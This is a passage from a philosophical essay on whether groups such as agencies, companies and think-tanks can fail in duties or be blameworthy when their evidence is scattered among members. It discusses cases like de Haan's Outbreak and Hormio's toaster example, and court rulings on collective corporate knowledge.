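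Collins responds that the company's founders or managers should probably have built up more trust among the drivers. If that was impossible or unreasonably demanding, then the company can't get its drivers to slow down, so it has no duty to. She compares this with a runner whose lungs couldn't last for 100 kilometres and who therefore has no duty to run that far, however much good it would do. On her view, either some member has failed at some point, or the group had no duty in the first place. She doesn't claim to have proved that there are no other counterexamples, but says she doesn't know what they would look like.

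The claim risks becoming true by stipulation, because whenever we can't find a member who failed, we can declare that the group was unable to act. But blameless ignorance is not much like a physical incapacity such as weak lungs. Collins herself holds that two journalists who don't know about each other's discoveries are able to bring down a government. By that standard, the two inspectors are able to bring about a recall, however good their reasons for not writing. If the agency had no obligation to recall the heater, the reason must be something other than inability, such as the evidence it had.

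The claim also depends on what counts as a failure by a member. Sam, an executive at Starbucks, could help the company meet its duty to ensure that coffee growers earn a decent wage. She doesn't do her part because she reasonably believes that her colleagues won't do theirs, but they would have joined her. On Lawford-Smith's account, Sam has done her duty by reasonably believing that acting would be pointless. Collins says that Sam has failed in her duty but isn't to blame, and compares her to someone who doesn't save a drowning toddler because he reasonably but wrongly thinks that he would drown too. On Collins's view, a false belief is enough for a member to fail, so failures by members are easy to find. If what members ought to do depends on their own evidence, Sam hasn't failed at all, and the weaker claim is much harder to defend.

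Some apparent counterexamples arise only because we judge the group and its members by different standards. Given all the facts, the agency ought to recall a dangerous heater, and the inspectors ought to compare notes so that it can. The same is true relative to the pooled evidence when both signs are present. A mismatch arises only if we judge the agency by the pooled evidence and each inspector by his or her own. That may be right, but it requires that the pooled evidence belong to the agency in the way that each inspector's evidence belongs to that inspector.

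### Three cases

The claims come under most pressure when information fails to reach the people who need it although nobody has obviously done anything wrong.

If a letter costs 2, it isn't worth sending, so neither inspector has failed by not writing, and neither has a manager who decides not to pay for such letters. Yet the pooled evidence supports a recall. If pooled evidence determines what the agency ought to do, then the agency failed to meet an obligation even though none of its members did, and both reduction and the weaker claim are false. A defender of either claim should therefore deny that the agency had the obligation. There is an independent reason to deny it, since the agency's best policy was not to pool the two signs.

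The denial is just as reasonable when nobody could have guessed that the pieces of information were related. Suppose an inspector notices that scorch marks have become more common since March. An accounts clerk knows that the factory changed its cleaning fluid in March, and a personnel officer who once studied chemistry knows that this fluid eats away insulation. Together they have ample evidence of a dangerous fault, but none of them had reason to tell the others what they knew. Collins accepts that the founders of a group can't reasonably be expected to equip it for every new situation. If nobody could reasonably have been expected to connect the three facts, the agency had no obligation to act on them.

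But even if nobody could have guessed this particular connection, the agency is blameless only if no reasonable practice would have caught the fault. A weekly meeting at which people mention anything odd might have revealed the connection, and so might a good search tool. If either would have been worth having in general, whoever runs the agency should have introduced it, and somebody has failed after all.

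In the third case, which comes from recent philosophical work on group ignorance, Yuri tests brake pads for a manufacturer and discovers that a new type cracks in certain cold conditions. He reports this through the company's old messaging system, which crashes several times before delivering his warning. Each crash sends the managers an automatic error message. They receive so many of these that they habitually ignore them, and they ignore Yuri's warning too. All their other evidence suggests that the pads are safe, so they put them on sale.

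Here it would be hard to deny that the company had an obligation not to sell the pads. It employs Yuri to find such faults, he found one, and his report reached the people who could act on it. We also can't explain the company's obligation by saying that somebody should have shared the information, because Yuri did. One might say he should have made sure his warning got through, especially if he knew how bad the system was. But even if he had done so by telephone, the company would still have been relying on a system that loses warnings.

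The natural reply is that the managers knew the messaging system barely worked and didn't get anyone to repair it. This is convincing, so the case is no counterexample to the weaker claim. But it doesn't show that the company's obligation reduces to its members' duties. The managers failed to get a messaging system repaired, whereas the company failed to keep dangerous brake pads off the market. It may not have been anyone's particular job to make sure that warnings got through.

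The case is harder if the failure is spread over several managers. Years ago, one manager closed the inspectors' telephone hotline because the messaging system was working well. Another later set up the automatic error messages. A third, reasonably believing that the hotline was still open, told everyone they could ignore the error messages because an inspector with urgent news would call. Each decision was reasonable given what that manager knew, but together they left the company with no reliable way to hear about a dangerous fault.

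Perhaps somebody should have sent a test message every month to see whether it got through. That would take almost no effort, and a great deal is at stake for a company that makes brakes, so it is hard to believe that everyone responsible for safety could reasonably have neglected it. But it is possible, since each director might have had good reason to think that another was arranging the tests. A defender of the weaker claim would then have to either say, with Collins, that a director who makes a reasonable mistake has still failed in her duty, or deny that the company was obligated not to sell brake pads that its own inspector had found to be unsafe. That denial is much less plausible than denying that an agency ought to act on evidence that wasn't worth collecting.

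## Whether a group can be blameworthy when no member is to blame for not knowing

When a company sells dangerous brake pads after its inspector has found the defect, people complain that the company should have known. The complaint can seem fair even if each person at the company has a good excuse for not knowing. De Haan argues that a group can be to blame for its ignorance when no member is to blame for theirs, and that this can be true even of a plurality, which isn't an agent.

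### Two silent scientists

His main example, called Outbreak, concerns two scientists, John and Eve, who work at a think-tank responsible for protecting the world from diseases X, Y and Z. John proves that virus X turns into a deadly, highly contagious hybrid under very specific conditions. Eve, who studies the environmental and social side of Y and Z, proves that in one region they create exactly those conditions. Together, the findings imply that an outbreak of the hybrid is imminent there. The think-tank expects members to share relevant findings and to keep what they hear confidential, and nobody has broken either rule before. John and Eve know they ought to share and have plenty of chances at meetings, but each keeps quiet for fear that a colleague will steal the idea and publish first. The outbreak kills hundreds of people, though there would have been time to prevent it if the two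 had compared results.

De Haan judges the case by two principles that other philosophers had already defended for individuals. According to the first, someone is to blame for an act done in ignorance, or for its consequences, only if she is to blame for not knowing that the act was wrong. According to the second, someone is to blame for not knowing a fact if and only if it was reasonable to expect her to take steps that would have prevented or ended her ignorance. Together, these principles explain why the doctor with the incomplete chart has an excuse and the one who misreads her chart doesn't.

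John couldn't have worked out that an outbreak was coming without Eve's finding, which she alone had and didn't share. So it wasn't reasonable to expect him to know this, and by the second principle he isn't to blame for his ignorance. By the first principle, he then isn't to blame for doing nothing to stop the outbreak. The same reasoning applies to Eve, because John also stayed silent. Each one's silence was wrong, but it excuses the other's ignorance.

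This excuse doesn't work for the two of them together. Between them they had everything they needed, they had many opportunities to talk, and the conclusion wasn't hard to draw. It was reasonable to expect *them* to know, so they are to blame for not knowing. De Haan compares this with surrounding a building, which several people can do together although none of them does it alone. Since they have no excuse for their ignorance, he concludes that they are also jointly to blame for failing to prevent the outbreak.

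Some philosophers, including Rosen and Zimmerman, think that ignorance is blameworthy only if it traces back to an occasion when the person knowingly did wrong. John and Eve meet this condition, because they know they ought to share. Others, such as William FitzPatrick, think that laziness or arrogance can be enough to make ignorance blameworthy. De Haan offers them a second version of the case, in which John is supposed to keep up with studies of viruses and Eve with environmental and social studies. Each crucial finding is in a study that one of them should have read but didn't bother to. Here they fail in duties to inquire rather than duties to share, but their excuses are the same. Even if John had done all his reading, he would have lacked the study that Eve should have read.

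The two product-safety inspectors resemble John and Eve if writing a letter is little trouble and both ignore a rule to log every sign of a fault. If writing a letter is more trouble than it is worth, we can't reasonably expect either inspector to write one, so we can't reasonably expect the pair to know about the fault. On de Haan's account, therefore, scattered evidence alone is not enough for collective blame. In both versions of Outbreak, each scientist has also done something wrong.

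However, the argument has a gap, because John could have ended his own ignorance by telling Eve what he had found. She would then have had both findings and, unless she was remarkably callous, would have told him that an epidemic was coming. In that case it was reasonable to expect John to tell her, and by de Haan's own principle he is individually to blame for not knowing.

A footnote in which de Haan answers a different objection suggests an answer to this one too. We can add a third scientist with a third finding, so that only all three findings together reveal the danger. As long as at least two of the scientists keep silent, nobody has all three. If John alone had spoken up, nobody would have learned that an outbreak was coming, unless his example had shamed the others into speaking too. This version supports de Haan's conclusion better than the original does.

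### Dividing the blame between them

De Haan distinguishes how much John and Eve are to blame from what they are to blame for. Each may be very much to blame for withholding a finding, but blaming them for that, however severely, doesn't blame anybody for not knowing about the outbreak or for letting it kill hundreds of people. De Haan therefore rejects the view that nobody is to blame for anything else.

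The reply is more convincing about the ignorance than about the deaths. John knew that he was withholding his finding and that this was wrong, and de Haan himself says that disaster was a reasonably foreseeable result of withholding such information in such a place. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, one thing people may need to be aware of to be responsible for an act is that it could have a certain consequence. John could easily have seen that his silence might lead to deaths, even though he had no idea that an outbreak was imminent. He is like someone who drives with brakes that he knows are faulty and hits a pedestrian. The driver couldn't have stopped in time, but he is still to blame for the injury because he shouldn't have been driving.

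De Haan considers the suggestion that John is to blame for the outbreak because he is to blame for withholding his finding. He answers that John still has an excuse for his inaction, since he couldn't have known there was anything to prevent. But this excuse covers only John's failure to raise the alarm, not his earlier decision to withhold his finding.

With three scientists, John can add that his silence made no difference, because the other two's silence was enough to keep everyone ignorant. That is a weak defence. If three people push a car off a cliff when two could have managed it, none of them makes a difference, but few of us would excuse them for that reason. So it seems that we can blame each scientist for the deaths. We would then need to blame them as a group only for the ignorance itself, and it is less clear that this matters much once each is blamed for the deaths.

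Another way to divide the blame draws on Goldberg's view that we are sometimes entitled to expect other people to know things. *Should have known* (Goldberg 2017) argues that this entitlement may come from a social practice, such as a profession, or from general moral and epistemic standards. De Haan reports that Goldberg thinks someone else can be to blame when a person doesn't know what he should have known. For example, a novice high-school baseball player costs his team the game because he doesn't know that a ball is still in play after hitting third base. He should have known, since players should know the rules, but the coach is to blame for never teaching him this one. Perhaps John and Eve are likewise to blame for each other's ignorance, in which case there is no ignorance for which only the pair is to blame.

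De Haan points out that the coach knows the rule, whereas John doesn't know that an outbreak is coming. More importantly, the coach could have made sure the player knew the rule by telling him, while John couldn't have made sure Eve knew of the danger, because she might have failed to draw the conclusion. This second point is awkward for de Haan because, in arguing that the two of them should have reached the conclusion, he says it wasn't too difficult. If they could be expected to reach it together, surely Eve could be expected to reach it once she had both findings. The version with three scientists avoids this problem, because John's finding wouldn't have been enough for Eve, however good she was at drawing conclusions.

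One could still blame John if people are to blame for someone else's ignorance whenever they fail to do something *necessary* for ending it. De Haan gives a good counterexample, in which a secretary forgets to book a laboratory for a scientist who is about to find a cure for a disease, and by then no laboratories are free for the next semester. The scientist couldn't find the cure without a laboratory, but it would be odd to blame the secretary for the scientist's ignorance of the cure. Blaming people whenever they fail to contribute to someone else's knowledge doesn't help either, since we would then have to blame people for far too much.

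Goldberg's distinction is more useful for the burnt house. The public may well be entitled to expect a product-safety agency to know about dangers that its own files reveal. If so, the owner is right to say that the agency should have known, but it doesn't follow that anyone is to blame, just as it doesn't in the baseball player's case.

### The think-tank and the missing duty

De Haan blames the two scientists together, but not the think-tank. Suppose the think-tank has ten members, has adopted the right rules, and does nothing to prevent members from sharing discoveries. If a member failed to carry out a task, the think-tank could notice and give the task to somebody else. But if a member keeps a discovery secret, there may be nothing for the others to notice. De Haan therefore holds that if the think-tank is a moral agent, it failed in an obligation but has an excuse, because it was organised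 in the right way.

This depends on how much we can reasonably expect of the think-tank. Scientists are well known to worry about losing credit for their discoveries, and the think-tank could have reassured them by keeping a dated record of who reported what. But everyone had always followed the rules before, so it had little reason to think the rules weren't enough, though this excuse would be much weaker after a second outbreak.

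In keeping with his general view of collective responsibility, de Haan also denies that blaming the scientists together commits us to saying that they had a duty together. He suggests that the ignorance in Outbreak was wrongful because it resulted from John and Eve each violating an individual duty to share. So someone who accepts the agency principle, on which pluralities have no duties, can still blame the pair. Outbreak is also no evidence against reduction, because every obligation that John and Eve violated may have been individual, even if some of the blame is collective.

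It is harder to see how anyone should respond to this blame. De Haan takes blameworthiness to mean that resentment, indignation and guilt are appropriate. A company that deserves resentment can at least apologise and change its rules. John and Eve aren't a group agent, so they can feel guilty only as individuals. But if neither is to blame for not knowing, it is unclear what either should feel guilty about, apart from having kept quiet.

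### The individualist reply

Many philosophers think we must hold groups responsible because some wrongs would otherwise go unaccounted for. In *Collective moral agency and self-induced moral incapacity*, de Haan (2022) describes this as the main argument for the responsibility of group agents. He cites David Copp's point that each member may have a legitimate excuse that the group lacks. Philip Pettit calls the result a deficit in the accounts.

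Szigeti (2014), in *Are Individualist Accounts of Collective Responsibility Morally Deficient?*, argues that they are not. On this view, if harm results from culpable wrongdoing by individuals, we can blame them. If it doesn't, nobody is to blame, though we may still owe the victim something. Szigeti defends this view with the example of a university committee voting on whether to give tenure to a candidate, who must be excellent in research, teaching and service.

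| | Research | Teaching | Service | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | no | yes | yes | no |
| Member B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

If the committee votes on each criterion separately, the candidate passes all three and gets tenure, although every member thinks she shouldn't. A rival might complain, and since every member opposed the decision, it seems that only the committee itself can have wronged the rival. But if the members had voted directly on tenure, the candidate could have complained that most of them thought she met each requirement. Christian List and Pettit have proved that no voting procedure can avoid such conflicts in every case. Szigeti concludes that neither the members nor the committee is to blame, because we don't normally blame agents when all their options are equally open to complaint. The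 disappointed candidate may still deserve another chance the following year, since the outcome depended partly on the choice of voting procedure, which had nothing to do with her merits.

This argument doesn't apply directly to scattered evidence. John and Eve had a good option, which was to talk to each other. But Szigeti's more general claim fits their case quite well, because we can blame each of them for keeping quiet and for the deaths that followed. He adds in a footnote that members of a group should care how their contributions combine with others', especially when the contributions are harmless separately but harmful together. A member who doesn't think about this may be individually responsible for the failure. By this standard, John couldn't defend himself by saying that his finding was harmless by itself.

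The general claim also applies to the inspectors when letters cost too much to be worth sending. In that case nobody has done anything wrong, so nobody is to blame for the fire. The agency might still have good reason to compensate the owner of the house, who has suffered from a policy that saves everyone else money.

Pettit worries that if we blame only individuals, people will have an incentive to set up organisations in which nobody is fully responsible for anything. Szigeti answers that people who deliberately do this are individually to blame for it. That seems right, but it doesn't cover cases where the organisation itself brings about the arrangement, or where nobody intends it.

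De Haan considers an organisation that makes itself unable to take in its members' evidence. He distinguishes excuses from *exemptions*. Someone with an excuse is a responsible agent who isn't to blame on this occasion, whereas someone with an exemption isn't, at least for the time being, a morally responsible agent at all. A group agent needs its members' evidence to reason about what it ought to do, so an organisation that can no longer take in that evidence might, in an extreme case, stop being a moral agent and escape blame altogether. De Haan replies that an organisation can always regain its moral competence by changing its rules. Once it has done so, we can blame it for what it did in the meantime if the loss of competence resulted from its own culpable decision.

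### When a company's ignorance is justified

The philosophers Alvarez and Littlejohn observe that there is little disagreement that blameless ignorance of the facts excuses people. It is harder to say when a group agent's ignorance is blameless.

The philosopher Biebel has proposed that ignorance excuses people if and only if it is justified. The same thesis can apply to group agents. On this view, three factors determine whether ignorance is justified. The first is whether the agent's belief fits the evidence the agent already has. This can't be the only factor, because a careless doctor who hasn't read a patient's chart properly has no evidence of an allergy, so her belief that the drug is safe fits what she knows. The second factor is whether the agent has done enough to find out more, by checking, asking or stopping to think.

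How much is enough depends on the third factor, the stakes. Suppose Clive tells a guest, Zaria, to help herself to tea, and she uses the black tea he was saving for his mother's birthday. She could easily have asked, just as the doctor could easily have read the chart, but we blame only the doctor, because much more depends on the doctor getting it right. The likelihood of a bad outcome matters as well as its severity. Any child might have developed a peanut allergy since last week, but the chance is so small that parents needn't worry about it every time they make a sandwich.

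Many philosophers reject *pragmatic encroachment*, the view that practical stakes affect whether a belief is justified. Rosen, for instance, thinks that someone can have a justified belief and still be blameworthy, or have an unjustified one and still have an excuse. But the disagreement is partly about the word "justified". Even someone who thinks justification depends only on evidence can agree that a doctor has to check more carefully than a guest making tea.

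For a group agent, doing enough to find out more includes making sure that information reaches the people who need it. The brake company failed in this duty, and individuals have no comparable one. A company also still has a duty to inspect its products after it sacks all its inspectors, even though no employee then has the job of inspecting them.

A case about artificial hips illustrates how a company can be culpably ignorant when none of its members is. Calvin is in charge of a new artificial hip at Acme. The company's scientists have tested it thoroughly and assure him that it is safe. Company policy also requires tests by independent laboratories, but waiting for them could cost Acme hundreds of millions of dollars and Calvin a large bonus. He has been right many times in his 25 years there, so the board lets him use his own judgement. Calvin sells the hips without waiting. The independent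 results then show a high risk of severe and possibly deadly infection.

According to the argument, Calvin personally was justified in believing that the hip was safe, because the scientists' evidence was strong and outside his job little depended on whether he was right. Acme wasn't justified, because its patients' lives were at stake and it hadn't done the tests that such stakes require. So Acme was culpably ignorant of the danger, though Calvin wasn't. Calvin is still at fault for knowingly ignoring the policy, and the board is at fault for letting him. The argument is therefore compatible with Collins's claim that whenever a group fails in a duty, some member has failed in one too, since the members' failures needn't be cases of ignorance.

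Calvin probably can't be separated from his job in this way. When he asked whether the hip was safe, he was deciding whether surgeons would put it into people. If his stakes include what happens to those patients, he needed the independent tests as much as Acme did, and he too was culpably ignorant. One could also say that strong evidence justified both Calvin and Acme in *believing* that the hip was safe, but neither was justified in *selling* it without further tests. We would then blame Acme for selling an insufficiently tested product, and wouldn't need to mention culpable ignorance.

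The inspectors are a better example of how the stakes can differ. On the earlier figures, a channel between them is worth 0.126 per model. If a database would cost 1,000, an inspector who handles ten models a year has only about 1.3 at stake, so it isn't worth 1,000 to him to find out what other people's files contain. For an agency that handles 100,000 models, the same channel is worth 12,600. So if the agency doesn't set up the database, its ignorance is unjustified, even though each inspector's may be justified. We don't have to divide anyone into a private person and an official to get this result. But somebody at the agency presumably has the job of thinking about all 100,000 models, and that person bears a lot of the blame.

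The evidence in the hip case also wasn't scattered, because Calvin had all the evidence that anyone at Acme had, and the missing results didn't exist yet. When evidence is scattered, the first factor is harder to apply, because it depends on which evidence the group has. If the agency has the pooled evidence, its belief that the heater is safe may not fit its own evidence. If it lacks the pooled evidence, any blame must come from the second factor and the stakes. So the thesis can't replace a theory of group evidence, although it rightly focuses on whether the agency did enough to find out.

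Brown (2022), in *Group excuse from blameless ignorance*, begins from the same thought, that if groups are morally responsible, they can have excuses just as individuals can. Her example is a government that defends its response to the coronavirus pandemic by saying it didn't know how infectious a new variant was. On the view she defends in *Groups as epistemic and moral agents*, we can't decide whether the government has an excuse by counting how many ministers have one. If a technician in a public laboratory discovered how infectious the variant was an hour before the government's decision, the government could still be blamelessly ignorant, even though someone who works for it knew. If instead each minister had good reason to think that another was reading the laboratory's reports, each may have an excuse, but it would be strange to accept "we all thought someone else was reading them"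 as the government's excuse.

Brown and Biebel agree that a group's excuse may differ from its members' excuses. If we combine Biebel's thesis with Brown's suggestion that groups learn from their members by something like testimony, the agency is to blame only if something was wrong with how it gathered or handled its inspectors' reports. That seems reasonable, since it doesn't hold the agency responsible for every fact that any employee happens to know.

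All this treats a group's ignorance as a matter of what it is justified in believing. *Group Ignorance* (2025) questions this approach, arguing that theories of group belief, justification and knowledge can't easily be turned into theories of group ignorance. It also claims that group ignorance comes in degrees. The agency is a plausible example, since it seems less ignorant of the fault than an agency whose inspectors have never seen the heater. Treating ignorance as an all-or-nothing excuse misses this difference.

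### Organisations that keep their members ignorant

In the cases so far, members have mostly been ignorant because others stayed silent or because there were too few tests. Hormio's *Culpable Ignorance in a Collective Setting* examines how organisations themselves produce ignorance. In her example, a company called Exciting Electronics switches to a cheaper toaster factory just before its busiest season. The new factory rushes the work and leaves some wires loose. Sharon, who works in sales and knows nothing about this, sells the toasters to Violet, a buyer for a chain of shops. The toasters soon start sparking, and one sets fire to a customer's house.

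Violet isn't to blame, because she had to rely on what Sharon told her. Whether Sharon is to blame depends on why she didn't know. Hormio uses an idea from the philosopher Holly Smith, who traces culpable ignorance to an earlier "benighting act", the failure that left the person ignorant. Sharon might have neglected to read a memo about the new factory. Or she might have heard about problems there from a colleague and failed to make the connection when she learned that the company had changed its supplier.

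Smith is concerned with individuals, each of whom is responsible for her own benighting act. Hormio argues that in an organisation somebody else may have committed it, or several people together. The managers might treat the names of suppliers as trade secrets. Those who pushed for outsourcing might refuse to hear that it has gone wrong. Product recalls might have become so taboo that nobody suggests one, though Hormio thinks this reduces the blame if nobody created the taboo on purpose. Or the company might have divided its work among so many departments that the news about the wires never reached the sales staff.

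The last possibility is most like the inspectors' case. Hormio says that an organisation can fail to draw a conclusion supported by its background knowledge because that knowledge is fragmented. Brown would deny that the organisation has this knowledge if only one employee has each part, but we can say instead that it failed to bring together knowledge available to it.

Hormio thinks that fragmentation can make an organisation culpably ignorant even if everyone in it means well. She takes this to be a counterexample to the view, held by many philosophers, that we can blame people only for ill will or a lack of moral concern. She distinguishes such ignorance from bad luck partly by looking at the organisation's *ethos*, meaning its central goals and commitments. If Exciting Electronics puts low prices before everything else and skips safety checks, it is taking a known risk, and it can't plead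 ignorance of something it could have found out if it had cared to. She adds that organisations have less excuse for ignorance than individuals do, because they can pay experts to investigate.

According to Hormio, a company can't settle the matter just by answering that the checks weren't worth the money, because a calculation of costs and benefits already contains moral assumptions. The same is true for the agency. The conclusion that a letter at a price of 2 isn't worth sending depends on assuming that leaving a dangerous heater on sale is only ten times as bad as an unnecessary recall. If it were a hundred times as bad, the letter would be well worth sending, and the inspectors' silence would be much harder to excuse.

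Hormio thinks that automation doesn't remove blame either. She imagines that Exciting Electronics uses a program to choose its suppliers. The new factory reports problems through an online form, the program classifies them as an acceptable risk, and no one at the company learns that the supplier has changed. But the company had decided which risks the program should accept, and we can blame the company for that decision.

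When the fragmentation is accidental, Hormio thinks the organisation isn't necessarily to blame for the first harm that results, but it must then examine how it passes on information and is negligent if it doesn't. This seems right for the brake company whose managers each made a reasonable decision but together left it without a reliable warning system. However, her account gives only limited support to the idea that a group can be to blame when no member has done anything wrong, because once the organisation has had a warning, there will usually be somebody who should have acted on it. John, Eve and Calvin had all done something wrong too, even if it wasn't failing to know.

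A group that isn't to blame may still have to respond to the harm. Hormio borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who lets a wasp into the house while letting the cat out. If the wasp stings a guest, Kutz isn't at fault, but he should show that he is sorry and offer some comfort. Similarly, an agency that blamelessly missed the fault in the heater should express its regret to the family whose house burned down, and perhaps compensate them. It should also ask why two signs of the same fault were in separate filing cabinets. If it doesn't change how it files reports and another house burns down for the same reason, everyone at the agency will have known about the filing problem, even if nobody knew about the fault.

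## How courts treat knowledge divided among employees or police officers

If the owner of the burnt house sued the product-safety agency, a court might have to decide what the agency knew. It could apply the *collective knowledge doctrine*, under which an organisation knows whatever its employees know between them, if they learned it on the job. This is close to pooled evidence, but it excludes private matters such as a lecturer's plan to move to another university.

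American courts have used the doctrine for two very different purposes. It makes a company responsible for something that perhaps no single employee knew, and it can justify a police search for which no single officer had sufficient grounds.

### The bank and its tellers

The best-known company case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court. Banks had to report any cash withdrawal of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer, James McDonough, went to the same branch and handed a teller between two and four cheques, each for less than $10,000 but together worth more. The teller gave him all the cash at once. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until 1985, after a grand jury demanded its records. A jury convicted the bank of 31 felonies. It acquitted McDonough and two head tellers,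 Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy, whom prosecutors had accused of helping the bank break the law.

The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The bank objected that this would let the jury convict it merely for having poor internal communications. The appeals court replied that the instruction was both proper and necessary because large companies divide work and knowledge among their employees. Quoting an earlier decision, it held that a company can't plead innocence just because no one employee had all the information and so could have understood what it meant.

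This reasoning would fit the case of the two inspectors well, but it probably made little difference in the bank's case. A single teller saw all the cheques and handed over all the cash, so knowledge of the withdrawals was not divided. Knowledge of the law might have been, but there was good evidence that several employees knew all they needed to. Both head tellers knew how McDonough made his withdrawals and that the bank had to file reports. Another teller, Simona Wong, testified that she knew these withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her so, and that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The judge had told the jury that the bank knew anything that even one employee had learned at work. If the jury believed Wong, it did not need to combine what different employees knew.

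Pooled knowledge alone was not enough to convict the bank, because the jury also had to find that it had broken the law *wilfully*. The judge said the bank had done so if an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an organisation had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties. To decide whether it had been indifferent, the jurors were to consider what the bank had done to teach its staff the law, to check that they followed it and to respond to warnings.

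We can't tell from the verdict which of these the jurors believed. Their acquittal of the head tellers suggests that they found indifference, though another employee might have acted wilfully, and juries aren't always consistent. The First Circuit held that the evidence was sufficient. Employees had suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker who was arranging his withdrawals to avoid the reporting rule, and the court said the jury could have found flagrant indifference in the employees' failure even to ask whether the withdrawals were reportable. On this reading, the bank was guilty because its staff had neglected a duty to ask, and the case supports adding up employees' knowledge much less than its famous jury instruction suggests.

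The case doesn't prove that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. The acquittal shows only that the jury had a reasonable doubt about those two tellers on that charge. They, or the branch's managers, may still have done something wrong.

### Scraps of innocent knowledge

Pooling could have mattered much more in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010). The company (SAIC) advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on possible rules for recycling slightly radioactive material, and promised the commission that it had no conflicts of interest. But it was also working for contractors on a project to recycle such material from government buildings in Tennessee. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which makes a company pay three times the damage it causes by *knowingly* submitting false claims for payment. The trial judge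 told the jury to pool the knowledge of all SAIC's employees. The jury found against the company, which had to pay about $6.5 million.

The appeals court set aside the fraud verdict and allowed a new trial. It agreed with an earlier decision by another court, which had objected that pooling lets a plaintiff prove a guilty mind from pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who may never have been in contact. Under the judge's instruction, the jury could have found that SAIC knew of the conflict even if no employee knew about both the commission's contract and the work in Tennessee, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The company would then have paid the penalty for fraud when it had at worst been negligent.

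The court thought that rejecting pooling wouldn't let companies escape liability by keeping their staff uninformed. Under the Act, a company acts "knowingly" if it is deliberately ignorant of the truth or recklessly disregards it. So if the way a company is organised prevents it from learning that its claims are false, a plaintiff may be able to use this to prove recklessness or deliberate ignorance. If the plaintiff can't prove either, the company isn't liable for fraud.

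One reason the D.C. Circuit gave for not following the bank decision was that the bank's guilt had depended on the wrongful intent of particular employees. This isn't quite accurate, since the jury could also convict the bank for organisational indifference. But the correction brings the two decisions closer together. Under both, knowledge scattered among employees is not enough for guilt, and a badly run organisation can be guilty without any pooling of what its employees know. The decisions disagree mainly about whether to add that the organisation *knew*.

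The appeals court still upheld the jury's finding that SAIC had broken its contract, for which the jury had awarded $78. SAIC's duty to avoid and disclose conflicts came from that contract, and it could break that duty without defrauding anyone. The bank's duty to report likewise came from the regulations and the size of each withdrawal, and didn't depend on what its tellers knew. In both cases the company already had the obligation, and the dispute about pooling was over how culpable it was for breaking it. Someone who thinks the agency had to recall the heater because of what was in its two files needs to show that scattered evidence can *create* an obligation, and neither decision shows this.

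### Lackey's criticism

Lackey rejects the collective knowledge doctrine as an account of what groups know. Her objection to Bird, that no individual can properly act on what nobody knows, applies here too. If three tellers each know a different third of the reporting rule, none of them has reason to fill in the form, so it is odd to say the bank knows something it has no way of using. In an example of Bird's, a scientist publishes a discovery, and everyone who knew of it later dies or forgets it. Bird thinks the scientific community still knows of the discovery because anyone can look it up, but Lackey thinks the community is only in a position to know of it.

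Lackey can still fault the bank. As Brown explains in *Lackey on group justified belief and evidence*, Lackey's conditions for justified group belief also cover evidence that members *should* have had. If a bank's tellers never compared what they knew, she can deny that the bank knew but still say that it should have known.

A lawyer might answer that the doctrine was meant as a legal fiction, not a theory of knowledge. The trial judge told the jury that the bank was "deemed" to know the rule if its employees knew all its parts between them. The law often treats people as if something false were true, and showing that a fiction is false doesn't refute it if its purpose is to be useful.

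That is a fair answer, but the law usually punishes people who knew what they were doing more severely than people who should have found out, and a court that uses this fiction to deem that a company knew something ignores the difference. The D.C. Circuit objected to the instruction about SAIC for much the same reason. Lackey's distinction also makes it easier to say what was wrong with the bank, because saying that it should have known, rather than that it knew, leads us to ask what it should have done to find out.

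### A duty to communicate

Australian judges have discussed a ground for pooling that the two American decisions don't mention. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), Marija and Dragutin Kojic had paid about $436,000 for a half share in some land that a business associate's company was buying. The bank lent the company $480,000 towards the price in return for a mortgage over the whole property that also secured the company's other debts. The Kojics' manager at the bank, Coombe, knew they were paying for a half share but not what the mortgage covered. The company's manager there, Barnden, knew the terms of the mortgage and had heard that the Kojics wanted a half share. The two managers never discussed it. In 2011 the bank took possession of the land and sold it.

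The trial judge combined what the two managers knew. He concluded that the bank had known its customers didn't understand what they were getting for their money, and had acted unconscionably by going ahead. He ordered it to pay the customers almost $637,000. The appeal judges unanimously reversed his decision. Chief Justice Allsop thought it would be startling if the bank had acted unconscionably when neither manager had done anything to deserve criticism.

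He added that pooling wouldn't have helped the Kojics anyway. They were experienced property developers with a professional conveyancer, so both managers could assume that somebody had explained the mortgage to them. Even with the managers' knowledge combined, the bank had no reason to think that the Kojics had misunderstood it. The case is a warning that judges who pool knowledge after the event can easily find more in the combined evidence than was there, because they know how things turned out.

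Allsop allowed that in some areas of law a court may add one officer's information to another's if the first had both a duty and an opportunity to pass it on. Neither Coombe nor Barnden had such a duty. The Kojics had asked Coombe only to arrange a payment, not to advise them. Justice Besanko preferred to leave the question for a case in which it mattered. A court would then have to decide, he noted, what kind of duty was enough and where it came from. But he criticised the trial judge for pooling the managers' knowledge on the ground that they were dealing with a single transaction. He thought that if there is a good reason to pool in such cases, it is a more basic fact, such as a duty to communicate, and that judges should state it.

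If this is right, a court has to establish what the members owed one another before it can say what the organisation knew. If the agency requires its inspectors to log every sign of a fault, a court could count both the scorch mark and the blown fuses against the agency. If the agency has no such rule, the court would have to ask the harder question of whether it should have had one. Otherwise, an agency could use its own bad organisation as a defence.

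The effects of sharing information also matter. Besanko quoted another judge's worry that unlimited pooling of employees' knowledge would have alarming consequences for large companies and might threaten people's privacy. For example, a bank customer doesn't usually expect their manager to discuss their affairs with the manager of another customer they are doing business with.

### Officers who don't tell each other

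In the United States, an officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to frisk someone and *probable cause*, a stronger ground, to make an arrest. Courts often refuse to admit evidence that police found by breaking these rules, to discourage further violations. When several officers are involved, a court has to decide whose grounds count.

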